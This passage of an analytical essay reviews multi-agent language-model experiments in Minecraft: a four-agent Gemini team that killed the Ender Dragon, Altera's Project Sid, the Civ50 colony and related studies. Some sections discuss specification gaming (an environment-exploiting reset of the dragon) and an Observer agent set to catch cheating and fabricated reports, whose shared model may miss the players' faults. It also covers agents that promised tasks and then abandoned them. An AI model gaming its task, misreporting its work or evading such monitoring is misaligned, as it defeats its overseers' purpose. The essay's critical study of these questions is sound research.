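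All four agents ran on the same model with the same instructions, so their specialisation must have come from chance, from where their characters were and from what they had already said and done. Once janesick had offered to make tools, the offer became part of everyone's history, and it was natural for janesick to keep to it. Two agents proposed plans in the chat and the team settled on roles within minutes, so the early roles weren't emergent in the narrow sense. Later patterns, such as gyldenia destroying six of the ten crystals, may fit that sense better if no plan assigned them.

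The rescue of the eyes looks like kindness, and Faldor and colleagues describe such acts as "looking out for each other". It was also useful, because the team needed twelve eyes to open the portal and had spent hours making them. A rescue that didn't help the team reach its goal would be better evidence of concern for a teammate. Researchers could check whether the agents also went back for a dead companion's useless items, such as dirt and rotten flesh. The paper's evidence can't show this, because it consists of counts of messages that match simple patterns, and a single message can match several of them.

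The void jumps come closest to breaking an instruction. The agents were told they could use any means within the survival rules but must not exploit flaws in the environment. Faldor and colleagues note that jumping into the void to get home is an ordinary shortcut. Emptying a dimension to reset a stuck dragon is a little different, because it relies on how the game unloads unused parts of the world. But it worked around a fault that was holding up the fight, and the agents still had to kill the dragon. Specification gaming would mean meeting the literal goal while defeating its purpose, for example by triggering the victory message without a fight.

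A fifth agent, the Observer, had the job of looking for such cheating. It also ran on Gemini 4 Argon but never played. Its instructions were to check the players' claims against the record, report specification gaming and fabricated results, and leave the game alone. It could intervene if a tool broke, but not to correct the players' strategy. It published a live report with a summary of progress, a log of verified events and its findings about technical problems.

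The Observer, which never joined the game or ran a program in it, flagged no specification gaming. Faldor and colleagues also found none when they checked a sample of the logs by hand. The two checks support each other to some extent, but the Observer is the same model as its teammates and might miss the same problems they do, and the manual check covered only part of the record. The absence of specification gaming is better supported for the victory itself, which is in the server log, than for everything the agents did to reach it.

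All the behaviours that Faldor and colleagues describe before the victory served the fight against the dragon, at least as the agents understood it, so none was an unprompted goal. Such a goal is most likely to have appeared on the day after the win, when the session continued although the agents had completed their task. The agents ran 2,839 programs in the whole session and 2,783 before the dragon died, which leaves 56 for that day. Faldor and colleagues don't describe what those programs were for.

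### How far one run goes

Faldor and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness, that they describe only a single run, the first they tried. It shows that this team could kill the dragon, but not how often it would succeed or whether the same roles, rules and rescues would appear again. Another team of the same four agents might argue for an hour about who makes the pickaxe, or never divide the work.

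The agents also had information that a human player lacks. Mineflayer revealed blocks behind solid rock and exposed the dragon's internal state, so when the agents reasoned about the fight, they based some of their rules on data that never appears on a player's screen. A human would have to work out the same rules by watching the dragon.

The model's prior knowledge also makes the social behaviour harder to interpret, because guides to Minecraft explain how a group should split up, what to keep in a shared chest and how to recover dropped items. Testing the agents in a game with unfamiliar rules would show how much of their teamwork carries over.

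Some of the published numbers look more impressive than they are. The run took 27 hours, but with four characters that is about 109 hours of play. A website that collects playing times gives a median of 45 hours for people to finish the main story. The characters also played on Easy, where monsters do less damage. The 2,783 programs averaged about 23 lines each, for a total of 63,313, and 22 per cent of them ended in an error. The server also restarted six times.

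The study's biggest gap is that Faldor and colleagues didn't report a run with a single Gemini agent, so nobody knows how much the teamwork helped. Four agents can gather more pearls than one, but they can also lose items to each other's mistakes and wait for each other's deliveries. White and colleagues' results suggest that a bigger team doesn't necessarily do better. A useful experiment would run one, two and four agents several times each. Repeating the four-agent runs without the shared memory or the chat would then show which parts of the cooperation the team depended on.

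### Was it the first?

Faldor and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, this is the "first end-to-end autonomous completion of Minecraft by AI agents". They limit the claim to runs that use only the standard Mineflayer library, without a world chosen in advance or other game-specific tools written by people. The claim needs these limits because the paper also names two community projects that had recently reported killing the dragon.

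In the first project, run by a developer called AI Bengineering in September 2026, a single agent running mostly on Claude Opus 5 won on Normal difficulty with 37 ready-made Minecraft tools. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*, it took 3 hours and 56 minutes and 388 tool calls, died once and cost about $93. The second project, by Malde, paired a planning model with another that selected actions. It used a fixed world popular with people who try to finish the game quickly, and Peaceful difficulty, on which most monsters don't appear.

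| | Gemini team | Claude agent | Malde's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Four | One | One planner with an action-selecting model |
| Difficulty | Easy | Normal | Peaceful |
| World | Random | Not stated | Fixed speedrun world |
| Help written by people | Mineflayer and its pathfinding plugin | 37 high-level tools | Not stated |
| Time to kill the dragon | 27 h 14 min | 3 h 56 min | Not stated |
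| Deaths | 605 | 1 | Not stated |

Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* repeats the claim with its limits but leaves out the earlier projects, while Exame's *IA do Google morre 605 vezes antes de zerar Minecraft* (2026) mentions that others had already defeated the dragon with different set-ups. Engadget gives the final cost as $810, which includes the Observer and the day after the win. The four players cost about $520 up to the victory, at an introductory price.

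Comparing the Gemini agents with the Claude agent is unfair to both. Claude faced stronger monsters and had no teammates, but it had high-level tools that someone had written for it. The Gemini agents had to write and debug their own, which may have caused many of their deaths. The models also differ, so we can't tell whether the model, the tools or playing alone explains the gap between Claude's one death and the Gemini agents' 605. Claude's run does show that killing the dragon doesn't require a team or a division of labour.

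## Project Sid: societies of up to a thousand agents

In September 2024 the start-up Altera announced Project Sid, which put up to a thousand agents into Minecraft to see whether a population of that size would organise itself as well as groups of four, which can agree on their jobs in a few chat messages. The agents took up trades, voted on a tax and spread a joke religion. Robert Yang, a neuroscientist, led Altera, which later renamed itself Fundamental Research Labs. He had closed his laboratory at MIT to build what he calls "digital humans".

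*Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker et al., 2024) describes the experiments and prints many of the prompts, so readers can see how much of each society Altera wrote in advance. The runs with more than a thousand agents overloaded the Minecraft server and left some agents unresponsive, so the largest society with published results had 500 members.

### Why agents contradicted themselves

Ahn and colleagues give the example of an agent, Bob, who asks another, Abby, for a pickaxe. One model call generates Abby's speech and another selects her actions. The first produces "Sure thing!" while the second sends her off exploring, and Bob tries to mine with a pickaxe he never received. Abby hasn't lied in any ordinary sense, because the two calls ran separately and nothing in the software compared their outputs.

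Such errors can also spread through an agent's history, as Diamond Maximizer's odd blocks may have done. If someone asks a villager with no food what it is eating and it answers "a bagel", it may later read that answer and conclude that it doesn't need food. Agents who heard the answer may believe it too.

A scaffold can avoid the problem by having one model call produce both speech and action, as Mindcraft does. Ahn and colleagues accept this but argue that it wouldn't work for an agent that also had to control its gaze, face and limbs. They also wanted agents to be able to answer a question or flee a monster while a slower process was still planning.

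Their scaffold, PIANO (Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration), therefore runs ten modules at the same time. The modules, which include memory, goal generation, social awareness, talking and skill execution, all read from and write to a shared record of the agent's state. Small, fast neural networks handle reflexes, while prompted language models do the slower work. A module called the cognitive controller receives selected information from the record, makes the high-level decision and broadcasts it to the others. The talking module then writes dialogue that fits the decision. With PIANO, Abby would first decide whether to hand over the pickaxe, and both her answer and her movements would follow from that decision.

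This is a sensible design, but the published experiments don't test it directly. Even Altera's stripped-down baseline kept the cognitive controller, along with memory and skill execution. No result shows how often agents contradicted themselves with and without the controller. Altera adds in *What is Project Sid?* that it deliberately let agents chat about ideas "detached from reality" in some contexts, so a mismatch between words and actions wasn't always a fault.

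The filter also let the designers shape an agent's character. For example, they could make it sociable by always passing information from the social module to the controller. In an interview with Mitchell (2025), *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world*, Yang says that Altera also prompted its agents to be pro-social, though telling a model that it is human already has much of that effect. To keep the agents active, Altera gave them a boredom counter, which rose over time and fell whenever another model call classified an event as interesting. Once the counter passed a threshold, the controller received the message "You feel bored." An agent that left its field to visit a neighbour might therefore have been responding to the counter.

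### Gathering items

The first experiment tested whether the agents could play Minecraft at all. Ahn and colleagues placed 25 agents too far apart to interact, started them with empty inventories and told them to explore and gather items. After 30 minutes the agents had an average of 17 different items each. Some had fewer than five and the best had 30 to 40, largely because some started in resource-rich places and others in caves. Agents gathered fewer items without the action awareness module, which compares what an agent expected with what happened. Each result in that comparison is an average of five runs.

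In a longer test, 49 agents together collected about 320 different items in four hours, roughly a third of all the items in Minecraft. They found diamonds within about half an hour. The best agents collected more than 70 items, compared with Voyager's 63, but Ahn and colleagues warn against a direct comparison because Voyager could perceive more of the surrounding blocks and kept its belongings when it died, and its developers measured progress in rounds of prompting, not minutes. The Sid agents also needed GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest general model, to perform this well.

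The agents were following an instruction here, so only their way of finding the items was unspecified. But Altera also found in this experiment that agents advanced fastest through Minecraft's tools when they talked little and pursued their own goals, while such agents failed at tasks that required cooperation, a conflict that affected the societies. In another scenario, a queen delegated work, such as crafting an iron pickaxe, to managers who passed it on to workers. If one agent failed to communicate, the others could drift further and further from the original goal.

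### Likes and dislikes

Ahn and colleagues next tested whether an agent could tell how others felt about it. In a closed room, a character named Lila spoke to the agent affectionately, then with annoyance, then affectionately again. A language model scored the agent's private summary of Lila from 0 (hate) to 10 (love), and the scores followed her mood. When the researchers removed the social awareness module, the scores no longer followed her mood.

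In a second test, a chef had to distribute a limited supply of bread, salmon and chicken among four hungry characters, some of whom liked him more than others. Over six runs he gave more to those he believed valued him. The task as described was to feed the hungry, so the favouritism may have been an unprompted goal, although the appendix doesn't include his prompt. The software also made favouritism likely, because its social module kept giving him information about how everyone felt about him.

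The experimenters gave each agent in a society of 50 a personality and let the agents choose whom to interact with for more than four hours. Afterwards, a language model scored how likeable each agent should be, based on its personality description. The model used the same prompt to score what the other agents had written about that agent. For agents known to at least five others, the two scores correlated at 0.81.

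The correlation shows that the agents ranked one another fairly well, but they greatly understated the differences. When an agent's description scored two points higher, its neighbours rated it only about 0.7 points higher on average. Without the social modules, the difference was about 0.3 points and the correlation was 0.62. Ahn and colleagues write that the agents' accuracy depended on those modules, but these figures suggest that the modules improved an ability the agents already had.

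The correlation also rose with the minimum number of observers the researchers required, from 0.65 with one to 0.91 with eleven. They suggest that agents may have formed a common view through gossip, or that opinions averaged out. Averaging alone could explain the rise, because the errors of eleven separate observers partly cancel. A log of what agents said about absent neighbours would be better evidence of gossip.

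Altera wrote the agents' personalities, so traits such as grumpiness were specified. The agents chose whom to approach and formed their own impressions of each other. Introverted agents attracted fewer relationships, and some agents liked others who didn't like them back.

### Choosing a job

To test specialisation, Ahn and colleagues put 30 agents in a village for 20 minutes. All had the same personality and remembered the locations of a farm, a pasture, a forest, a mine and the town hall. Their shared mission was to survive and create an efficient community. Every five to ten seconds, each agent reconsidered its subgoal after reading a summary of what the others were doing.

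The villagers became farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths, and mostly kept their jobs. When the experimenters removed the social awareness module, the agents tended to choose the same roles as one another and didn't stay in them.

The variety of jobs can be expressed as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents in role i. A village of 30 gatherers has an entropy of 0, while one with five agents in each of six roles has an entropy of about 2.6. Removing the social module lowered the entropy. This result comes from three runs per condition.

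This ablation is the project's best evidence of emergent behaviour in the narrow sense. No prompt assigned anyone to the farm, and each agent chose only its own subgoal. An agent has a reason to avoid the most obvious job only if it knows that others are already doing it, for example that six agents are already farming. The division of labour therefore seems to have come from agents adjusting to one another rather than from chance or their positions.

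The persistence of the jobs is less impressive. The prompt told agents to keep their subgoal unless they lacked one or had accomplished it, and a subgoal like "ensure a stable food supply" is never finished. Oddly, though, agents without the social module kept switching. If they had the same instruction, it wasn't enough, but Ahn and colleagues don't say whether these agents still received the full prompt. Running the full system without that instruction would show how much it contributed.

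The prompt also forbade agents to build or to choose the role of builder, because their spatial skills were poor. This removed one of the most obvious jobs in Minecraft. Yet the researchers describe some agents as builders who spent their time crafting fences. The label came from GPT-4o, which inferred each agent's job from its last five subgoals, a span of less than a minute. Some labels were arbitrary. The researchers acknowledge that one "engineer", who planned to automate a farm, could equally have been labelled a "farmer".

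The agents' actions fit their role labels, so they did more than talk about their jobs. Farmers mostly gathered seeds and prepared soil, artists picked flowers, and guards crafted fences. Most actions were largely exclusive to one role.

In two variants, the experimenters changed only the village's mission. Some agents became scouts and strategists when the mission was to create a military society with strong defences, and curators and collectors when it was to create an artistic village. The mission largely determined which kinds of jobs existed, and the agents decided among themselves who took them.

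### Voting on a tax

The tax experiment began with a constitution, written by Altera, that required 25 citizens to deposit 20 per cent of their belongings in community chests. Three other agents, the influencers, campaigned for either lower or higher taxes. A final agent, the election manager, lived far away and handled the paperwork.

Each run lasted 20 minutes. Every two minutes the citizens received a signal to pay taxes and had 20 seconds to do so. Five minutes in, the citizens and influencers commented on the constitution. The election manager turned the comments into amendments, the citizens voted, and the new constitution reached everyone at the ten-minute mark. Five more rounds of taxation followed.

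Before the vote, citizens paid roughly the required 20 per cent. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the new constitution lowered the rate to between 5 and 10 per cent, and average payments fell to 9 per cent. Across four runs of each kind, payments went down after anti-tax campaigns and up after pro-tax ones.

Ahn and colleagues also ran a version in which the vote had no effect on the constitution. Payments then stayed about the same, whichever side the influencers were on. This shows that the influencers changed behaviour by changing the law. Hearing complaints about high taxes did not by itself lead citizens to pay less, even though there were no police. Yang told Mitchell that the language model supplies the common sense that people should follow laws.

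How much the influencers swayed the citizens is harder to judge. The sample anti-tax personality included the belief that the rate should be "around 5-10%", the same range as in the amended constitution. The influencers may have persuaded the citizens to ask for it. But the influencers also submitted comments, and the election manager drafted its amendments from everyone's comments. The range could therefore have passed from Altera's prompt through an influencer's comment into the law, with the citizens only voting to approve it. Barring influencers from commenting would distinguish the two routes, and a run without influencers would show what the citizens wanted without lobbying.

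When the researchers used baseline agents, which lacked the social, goal and grounding modules, payments rose after the vote under both campaigns. They conclude that these modules are necessary for influence to spread, but because the baseline lacked all three, it can't show which of them mattered.

One unspecified behaviour appears only in a figure caption. In several runs, the guard stood by the tax chests even when no tax was due, while the other citizens were out gathering resources. Altera had made the agent a guard but, in the researchers' account, the agent itself decided what to protect. The chests were a reasonable choice, since they held everybody's taxes.

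### Eco-villages and pranksters

The largest analysed society had 500 agents and ran for two and a half hours. Six towns had 33 agents each, and the other 302 lived in the countryside. A language model randomly generated the personalities of all the agents except 20 priests.

Ahn and colleagues studied how "memes" (shared ideas and interests) spread among these agents. A language model summarised the agents' goals and produced a list of topics, such as dance parties, meditation circles and talent shows. The researchers then counted keywords related to these topics in each agent's goals. On average, townspeople mentioned the topics more often than rural agents did. The most popular topic was the environment in Woodhaven and pranks in Clearwater.

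The researchers conclude that ideas need a certain density of contacts to spread, and that towns develop separate cultures. The first conclusion fits the difference between town and countryside. The second needs more runs, since pranks could catch on in a town of 33 agents just because the random generator put two keen pranksters there. The agents' memories also described Woodhaven as a village in a forest, which may have led the language model to suggest planting trees. Rerunning the simulation with the personalities shuffled between towns would show whether Woodhaven's agents took up tree planting again.

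Two of the 13 topics on the list concerned the pasta religion that Altera had introduced. Another, "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", was a fault that made agents fixate on one resource. When several agents do the same thing, the cause may therefore be a software problem rather than a shared culture.

### Twenty priests of the Flying Spaghetti Monster

Pastafarianism is a real parody religion whose god is the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The 20 priests all started in the town of Meadowbrook, where they made up about 60 per cent of the residents. Their prompts described them as passionate believers who "cannot help but" invite others to join, and as talented at linking the faith to other people's interests. Their preaching was therefore specified behaviour. The experiment tested whether the other 480 agents would adopt the religion.

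Ahn and colleagues counted an agent as a direct convert once it used the word "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert once it said "pasta" or "spaghetti". Both groups grew steadily and were still growing after two hours. Pastafarianism also reached other towns as priests and converts travelled.

The keywords are weak evidence of belief. An agent that told a priest to stop talking about the "Spaghetti Monster" would count as a direct convert, and would remain one because the researchers allowed agents to move up the scale but never down. The number of converts therefore could not have fallen, even if every agent had lost interest. The researchers calculated the religion's area of influence from how far each convert's voice carried, so the area could grow just because a convert moved.

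The method measures contact better than belief. Minecraft has no pasta, so an agent that mentions it has probably heard about it from another agent. The researchers recorded which agent first exposed each convert to a keyword, and could trace the words between agents. To measure belief, they could have asked agents in private whether they followed the religion, or counted those who invited others to join.

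A story Yang told Mitchell illustrates such active support. Altera's technical chief entered a running simulation and found torches all over the ground, and the team used the records to trace how they got there. Some agents could not find certain villagers and told the mayor, who proposed a search party and mentioned it to his son. The son had recently converted to Pastafarianism, and the priest was planning a religious event. He suggested combining the search and the event into a pasta party, where everyone would plant torches to guide the lost villagers home, and persuaded others to join in.

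Yang calls this "completely emergent". Altera had told the priest to spread the religion and the mayor to run the town, but hadn't mentioned torches or a party. The agents chose the search as a way to run the town, and the party helped both the search and the religion. One agent proposed the plan and recruited others to carry it out, so it wasn't emergent in the narrow sense. It is still the most inventive unspecified behaviour reported from Sid. Like janus's stories about Sonnet, it is weak evidence because it is an anecdote from one run, although Altera had the logs.

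### The press account

Many articles implied that Altera had just started the agents and watched. OODA Loop's *These AI Minecraft characters did weirdly human stuff all on their own* repeats MIT Technology Review's summary that the agents were "left to their own devices" and developed their roles after "just a nudge through text prompting". Tom's Guide's *A company gave 1,000 AI agents access to Minecraft* says they had "total autonomy".

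The company encouraged this reading. In a launch post quoted by Dataconomy, Yang announced "truly autonomous agents" with an "emergent economy, culture, religion, and government". The technical paper, however, calls Pastafarianism a "fixed doctrine" that priests introduced, and explains that the experimenters established the first tax laws because agents couldn't yet develop their own. Tom's Hardware's *AI created a Minecraft AI village with up to 1,000 inhabitants* also reports that the testers got some agents to spread the religion.

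The articles describe other events for which the paper gives no evidence. According to Tom's Guide, the agents adopted gems as a currency and priests bribed the townspeople. BBC Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village* identifies the currency as emeralds. These events may have happened in other runs, but without prompts or logs there is no way to tell whether the priests thought of bribery themselves. An agent that used emeralds was following the custom of the game, since Minecraft's own computer-controlled villagers trade in them.

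Accounts also differ on how much people intervened. According to a launch report reproduced on Slashdot, the agents could operate for hours or days without human intervention. Yang told BBC Science Focus that groups got stuck in endless polite agreement or chased impossible goals, and that Altera had to introduce countermeasures to keep the society from collapsing. These accounts could both be true if Altera changed the software between runs. In that case, people saw the societies that Altera produced after fixing earlier failures, and we would need a count of the failed versions to know how readily such agents form a stable village.

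Yang told Mitchell that Altera let about half a million players try the agents, and that players were annoyed when an agent agreed to do something and then didn't. Some agents said they wanted to do their own thing and ran off. BBC Science Focus compares this with Bostrom's paperclip machine. The comparison is a stretch, since Altera had designed the agents to maintain their own goals and to get bored, so one that wanders away from a player is behaving much as designed.

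### How much was seeded

The table separates what the experimenters supplied from what they left to the agents.

| Experiment | Supplied by Altera | Left to the agents | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Orders to explore and gather | What to collect and how | 5 per version |
| Chef | Limited food, characters who liked or disliked him | Who received how much | 6 |
| Fifty-agent society | Personalities | Companions and opinions of them | One analysed |
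| Jobs | Mission, map, shared personality, orders to keep a subgoal and not build | Which job to take | 3 per version |
| Tax | Constitution, voting system, signals to pay, influencers | Payments, comments, votes | 4 per version |
| Memes | Towns, random personalities | Topics | 1 |
| Religion | Doctrine, 20 priests with orders to convert | Whether to repeat and spread it | 1 |

Some experiments need seeding. A researcher has to start a rumour to follow it through a town, and the tax experiment could compare two campaigns only because Altera had written both. Seeding becomes a problem when someone counts the supplied part as a discovery. There is good evidence that agents in the religion experiment repeated a religion that other agents preached to them, but they did not invent it.

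Even the unseeded parts may come from the model's training text, so Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations cannot show democracy, money or communication systems arising from nothing. They also list as limitations that the agents lacked vision and spatial reasoning, which limited building, and that they lacked strong innate drives such as survival and curiosity.

*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) makes a broader criticism based on the agents' missing drives. It argues that emergence is easy to produce, because even a handful of simple rules can generate complicated patterns, but that cooperation and the enforcement of norms require individuals who could gain by acting against the group. Language-model agents have nothing at stake, the paper argues, so their apparent cooperation isn't what social scientists want to explain.

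In Project Sid, this objection applies most strongly to the tax experiment. A human who pays a 20 per cent tax gives up something they want, and the puzzle is why people do it when nobody is checking. A Sid citizen with a builder's personality had some use for its planks, but nothing important in the experiment depended on them. A stronger experiment would make food so scarce that paying the tax put a citizen's survival at risk, and test whether citizens still paid. The objection matters less for the division of labour, which can be useful even when nobody has a reason to cheat.

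The number of runs is also small. Yang told Mitchell that repeat runs from the same starting point turned out "pretty different". Three or four repeats can be enough to show a large and consistent effect, such as the opposite results of the two tax campaigns, but the results on memes and religion come from a single run, which can't show whether an effect is consistent.

### Newer models in other societies

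Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Sid's experiments with models from 2025 or 2026. The specialisation test would be the easiest to repeat, because it needs only 30 agents for 20 minutes and the central prompt is in the appendix. It would also be worth repeating, because Altera's agents performed well only with GPT-4o, and agents running on newer models might divide the work even without the social module.

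The closest later study, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), took place outside Minecraft. It ran five simulated towns for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed them. The agents had assigned roles, such as engineer or conflict mediator, and had to maintain their resources to keep functioning. They could propose rules at the town hall, including rules that deleted an agent, and a proposal needed 70 per cent of the vote to pass.

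The towns began with identical roles and rules, but their outcomes ranged from stable government by discussion to the loss of the whole population. Akkil and colleagues saw the towns diverging within the first week. They also found that agents running on the same model behaved differently in the mixed town than in a town where every agent used that model. Sid couldn't have shown this, because all its agents used a single company's model.

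The differences between the towns may be due to the models, but the study had only one town of each kind. If repeat runs of this simulation vary as much as Yang says Sid's did, two Claude towns might also have ended differently from each other.

Newer agents have also taken up a religion without researchers appointing any priests. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) examined 27,269 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and reports that religion emerged "organically". The best-known example, Crustafarianism, had five tenets, treated consciousness as a form of moulting, and had 51 subscribers, or about one agent in 500. People set up the agents on such a network and can instruct them, so the idea may still have come from a human. The study also measures social institutions by counting mentions, with 99,952 for governance alone. This has the same problem as Altera's pasta count, because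 agents can mention a government without having one.

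## Fifty agents told to build a civilisation, and rival models in competition

Altera wrote Project Sid's constitution, its religion and many of its agents' personalities in advance. *Agents in Games*, a study from late October 2026, specified much less. Y Combinator Labs, the laboratory of the American start-up investor Y Combinator, ran the study with Olam Labs, which builds environments for testing groups of agents. In the first experiment, Civ50, fifty agents spent three hours in one Minecraft world and were told only to build a thriving civilisation. They ended up with a leader and a ban on throwing food, and they went hungry. In two further experiments, teams of GPT agents played against teams of Claude agents.

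### Three hours in the colony

All fifty agents ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model. Xataka calls it "GPT-6 Sol", but the other press reports call it GPT-6.1 Sol, as does Xataka in its account of the later matches. The software was built on Mindcraft and Mineflayer, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*. Each agent could explore, gather materials, build, run programs and write to the others. Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado* adds that the agents had a directory of everyone's names and a shared space for plans and documents. No agent held an office at the start.

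Within 90 seconds the agents had cut down nearly every tree near their starting point. Of the other 49 agents, 46 sent their first direct message to Ada, whose name was first in the directory. Ada drew up a plan for what to build and where to store things, and the others started asking for her approval before they acted. The colony never held an election, as Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen* points out.

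Then it got dark. A full Minecraft day, including the night, lasts 20 minutes, and 22 characters died before minute 20. Vera killed a zombie and a skeleton while putting up torches, and then a spider killed her. The dead came back immediately in an earthen pit, without their equipment. The pit was the colony's priority until morning and later became the settlement's main cellar.

Xataka reports 34 deaths that night. Berliner Zeitung and Ámbito give 34 as the total for the whole run, and Head Topics' *Minecraft AI experiment shows risk aversion and starvation under Ada's leadership* also gives 22 for the first day, so Xataka seems to have mistakenly attributed the total to that night. The colony therefore had only 12 more deaths in the remaining two hours and forty minutes.

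After the third night, which would have ended about an hour into the run, Ada called off unnecessary excavation, building work and distant expeditions. She told the agents to wait in lit, closed shelters until they received a short task.

Food ran short. Some agents became fishers, cooks or couriers, and Ines kept a ledger of who was hungry and which chest held which fish. Bram asked eleven colleagues for string to make a fishing rod, then killed a spider to get it himself. By the time he had the rod, he was hurt and hungry. The river was 70 blocks away, about a 16-second walk, but Head Topics reports that he judged the trip too dangerous and gave the rod to another agent.

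Ada threw a piece of chicken to Noor, who was hungry, but Esme picked it up and ate it. After a review that avoided blaming anybody, the agents made it a rule to put rations in chests labelled with the recipient's name and not to throw food. PlayGround.ru's *Ученые поручили 50 агентам ИИ построить цивилизацию в Minecraft* says that Esme ate bread, but Berliner Zeitung, Ámbito and Xataka say chicken.

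In the best-known episode, four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to use one piece of bone meal, Minecraft's fertiliser, on one wheat plant. A piece of bone meal advances wheat by two to five of its seven growth steps. A ripe plant yields one wheat, and a loaf of bread takes three. Unless the bone meal was in a shared chest, the agent carrying it was already the only one who could use it.

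By the end, the agents had exchanged about 5,900 messages. They had shelters, records and procedures, and some of them were still hungry.

### From the directory to a leader

The press reports suggest that one agent became the leader because the directory gave nearly everyone that agent as a first contact. They also suggest that the deaths made the colony cautious, which reduced the food supply, and that mishaps led to rules.

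There is good evidence that the directory made Ada everyone's first contact. If the other 49 agents had chosen at random, only about one would have chosen her. All of them ran on the same model and presumably saw the same list, so even a mild preference for the top name could have appeared in almost all of them. Fifty people with a contact list would probably have spread their first messages more widely, because some would have written to a friend or to whoever was nearby.

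Ada's name may also have helped, because a language model might associate it with the competence of Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician often called the first programmer. The other names in the reports, such as Bram, Esme, Ines, Noor and Vera, would fit an alphabetical list. If the list was alphabetical, this run can't separate the effect of Ada's name from the effect of its position.

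With 46 agents writing to her, Ada probably knew more about the colony than any other agent, and she used the shared documents to publish a plan. Being the first contact didn't automatically make her the leader, since she could have told the others to ask someone else. Xataka writes that the agents noticed they needed a coordinator and went to the list to find one. The counts fit that account, but they also fit agents that only wanted to say what they were doing. The text of those first messages would show whether the agents asked for orders or reported on their work.

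Ada's leadership is emergent in the narrow sense because no instruction called for a leader and it resulted from dozens of separate decisions. In Project Sid, by contrast, Altera assigned some agents positions such as priest or election manager. Ada's settlement plan was a chosen means of building the civilisation.

Ada received 616 direct messages in three hours, or one every 17 or 18 seconds. If agents waited for her approval, the colony could move only as fast as one model could read and reply, whatever that model's character. Some of the delay that looks like a preference for procedure may therefore have been time spent waiting for Ada's replies. The 11 minutes spent on the bone meal may also include time that four busy agents spent waiting for one another's model calls.

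Anthropic tested the effect of a formal hierarchy in swarms of agents that built video games for 12 hours. One prompt told the agents only to form teams and work together. A second specified the types of team, such as core programming or play-testing, and a third made one agent the CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it. The prompts made little difference, and the games were bad under all three. This is a reason not to blame hierarchy alone for Civ50's troubles, but the test is weak because, when every group fails, it is hard to tell whether a boss would have helped or hindered a group that could otherwise succeed.

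### From deaths to hunger

The evidence that the deaths made the agents more cautious is mostly their timing. Twenty-two characters died early in the run, the agents abandoned many of their ambitious first projects, and Ada later ordered everyone into shelters. But most of the deaths came during the first night, and she gave the order after the third. The reports don't include how many of the other 12 deaths came before the order, so it is unclear whether a second wave of deaths prompted it or whether it saved anyone.

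The caution is also out of proportion to what the colonists lost by dying, which was some early equipment. The four Gemini agents that killed the Ender Dragon died 605 times and kept going, so losses don't make every group of agents cautious. Adjusted for the number of characters and the length of each run, the Gemini agents died about 24 times as often as the colonists.

One difference between the two groups was their goals. The group trying to kill a dragon could still succeed after a character died, as long as somebody came back with a sword. An agent told to build a thriving civilisation could reasonably regard 22 deaths in the first 20 minutes, nearly half the inhabitants, as failure. The retreat may therefore have come partly from the instruction.

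Another OpenAI model became less ambitious after a large loss. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour test of GPT-6 Astra in Minecraft by the company Vals AI. A creeper, a monster that explodes, destroyed the chest holding Astra's most valuable items and the bed where its character would have reappeared after dying. Astra then farmed potatoes for several hours and wrote itself notes about creepers, including one recording that a tall green thing had turned out to be sugar cane. Vals AI thought the model "appeared defeated". Securing a steady supply of food is also sensible after such a loss, although several hours is a long time to spend on it.

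The next step in the chain, from caution to scarcity, is less obvious. Agents waiting in a shelter gather no food, but they also need very little, because hunger in Minecraft comes mainly from healing wounds and from exertion such as sprinting, jumping, fighting and digging. The order to wait in shelters should therefore have reduced the colony's need for food as well as its supply.

The shortage may thus have begun before the order, when fifty characters were running, fighting monsters and recovering from injuries in a small area with few animals. Or the agents may have stayed active inside the shelters, digging out cellars and carrying things between chests. A record of every character's hunger bar and the food in the chests would show when supplies began to fall. If they were already low after the first night, Ada's order only prolonged a shortage the agents would have faced anyway.

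How serious the hunger was also depends on the difficulty setting, because starvation is fatal only on Hard. Bram's hunger may have kept him from healing or sprinting, so he had some reason to worry about monsters on the way to the river, but this was excessive for a 16-second walk in daylight.

### From a mishap to a rule

The chicken incident is the clearest case of a mishap producing a rule, because the change appears in the messages. According to Berliner Zeitung, the English word "throw" occurred in 7 messages before the incident and 125 afterwards, of which 85 were warnings. Even without the warnings, the count rises from 7 to 40, possibly because the agents had more food to hand over later in the run. The warnings are hard to explain without the incident.

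The rule was also more sensible than the jokes about it suggest. Minecraft players hand over an item by dropping it near the recipient, and any character who comes close enough picks it up automatically. Esme may have picked up the chicken just by walking past, without her model deciding to take it, although either a model call or an automatic eating function must have made her eat it. Putting the food in a labelled chest prevents accidental pickups.

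The waste came from repeating the rule 85 times, because every agent that reads a warning uses some of its limited context on it and may pass it on. A single line in the shared documents would have been enough, provided that the agents read them.

One incident can't show that the rest of the administration arose the same way. None of the reports connects the fertiliser appointment with an earlier accident involving bone meal. Agents also asked permission to remove grass, which looks more like an extension of Ada's authority than a response to a mishap. The ledger had a simpler purpose, since anyone distributing fish has to know who needs it. The agents chose all of these as ways to keep the colony going, even those that used up more than they could produce.

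The instruction to build a civilisation may have encouraged the agents to appoint officials and keep records. In most of the books and games that a model learned from, a civilisation has a government, storehouses and occupations. Fifty agents told to keep everybody fed might have appointed fewer officials and caught more fish. The agents must also have received text about how to send messages, run programs and use the directory. Mindcraft's opening message included an instruction to share resources, and if Civ50's prompt had a similar line, that would explain some of the rationing. The researchers have published their software on GitHub, so others can check the prompt before repeating the run.

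A repeat could change one part at a time.

| Change | What should happen if the suggested cause is right |
|---|---|
| Show each agent the directory in a different random order | First messages scatter, and Ada has no special position |
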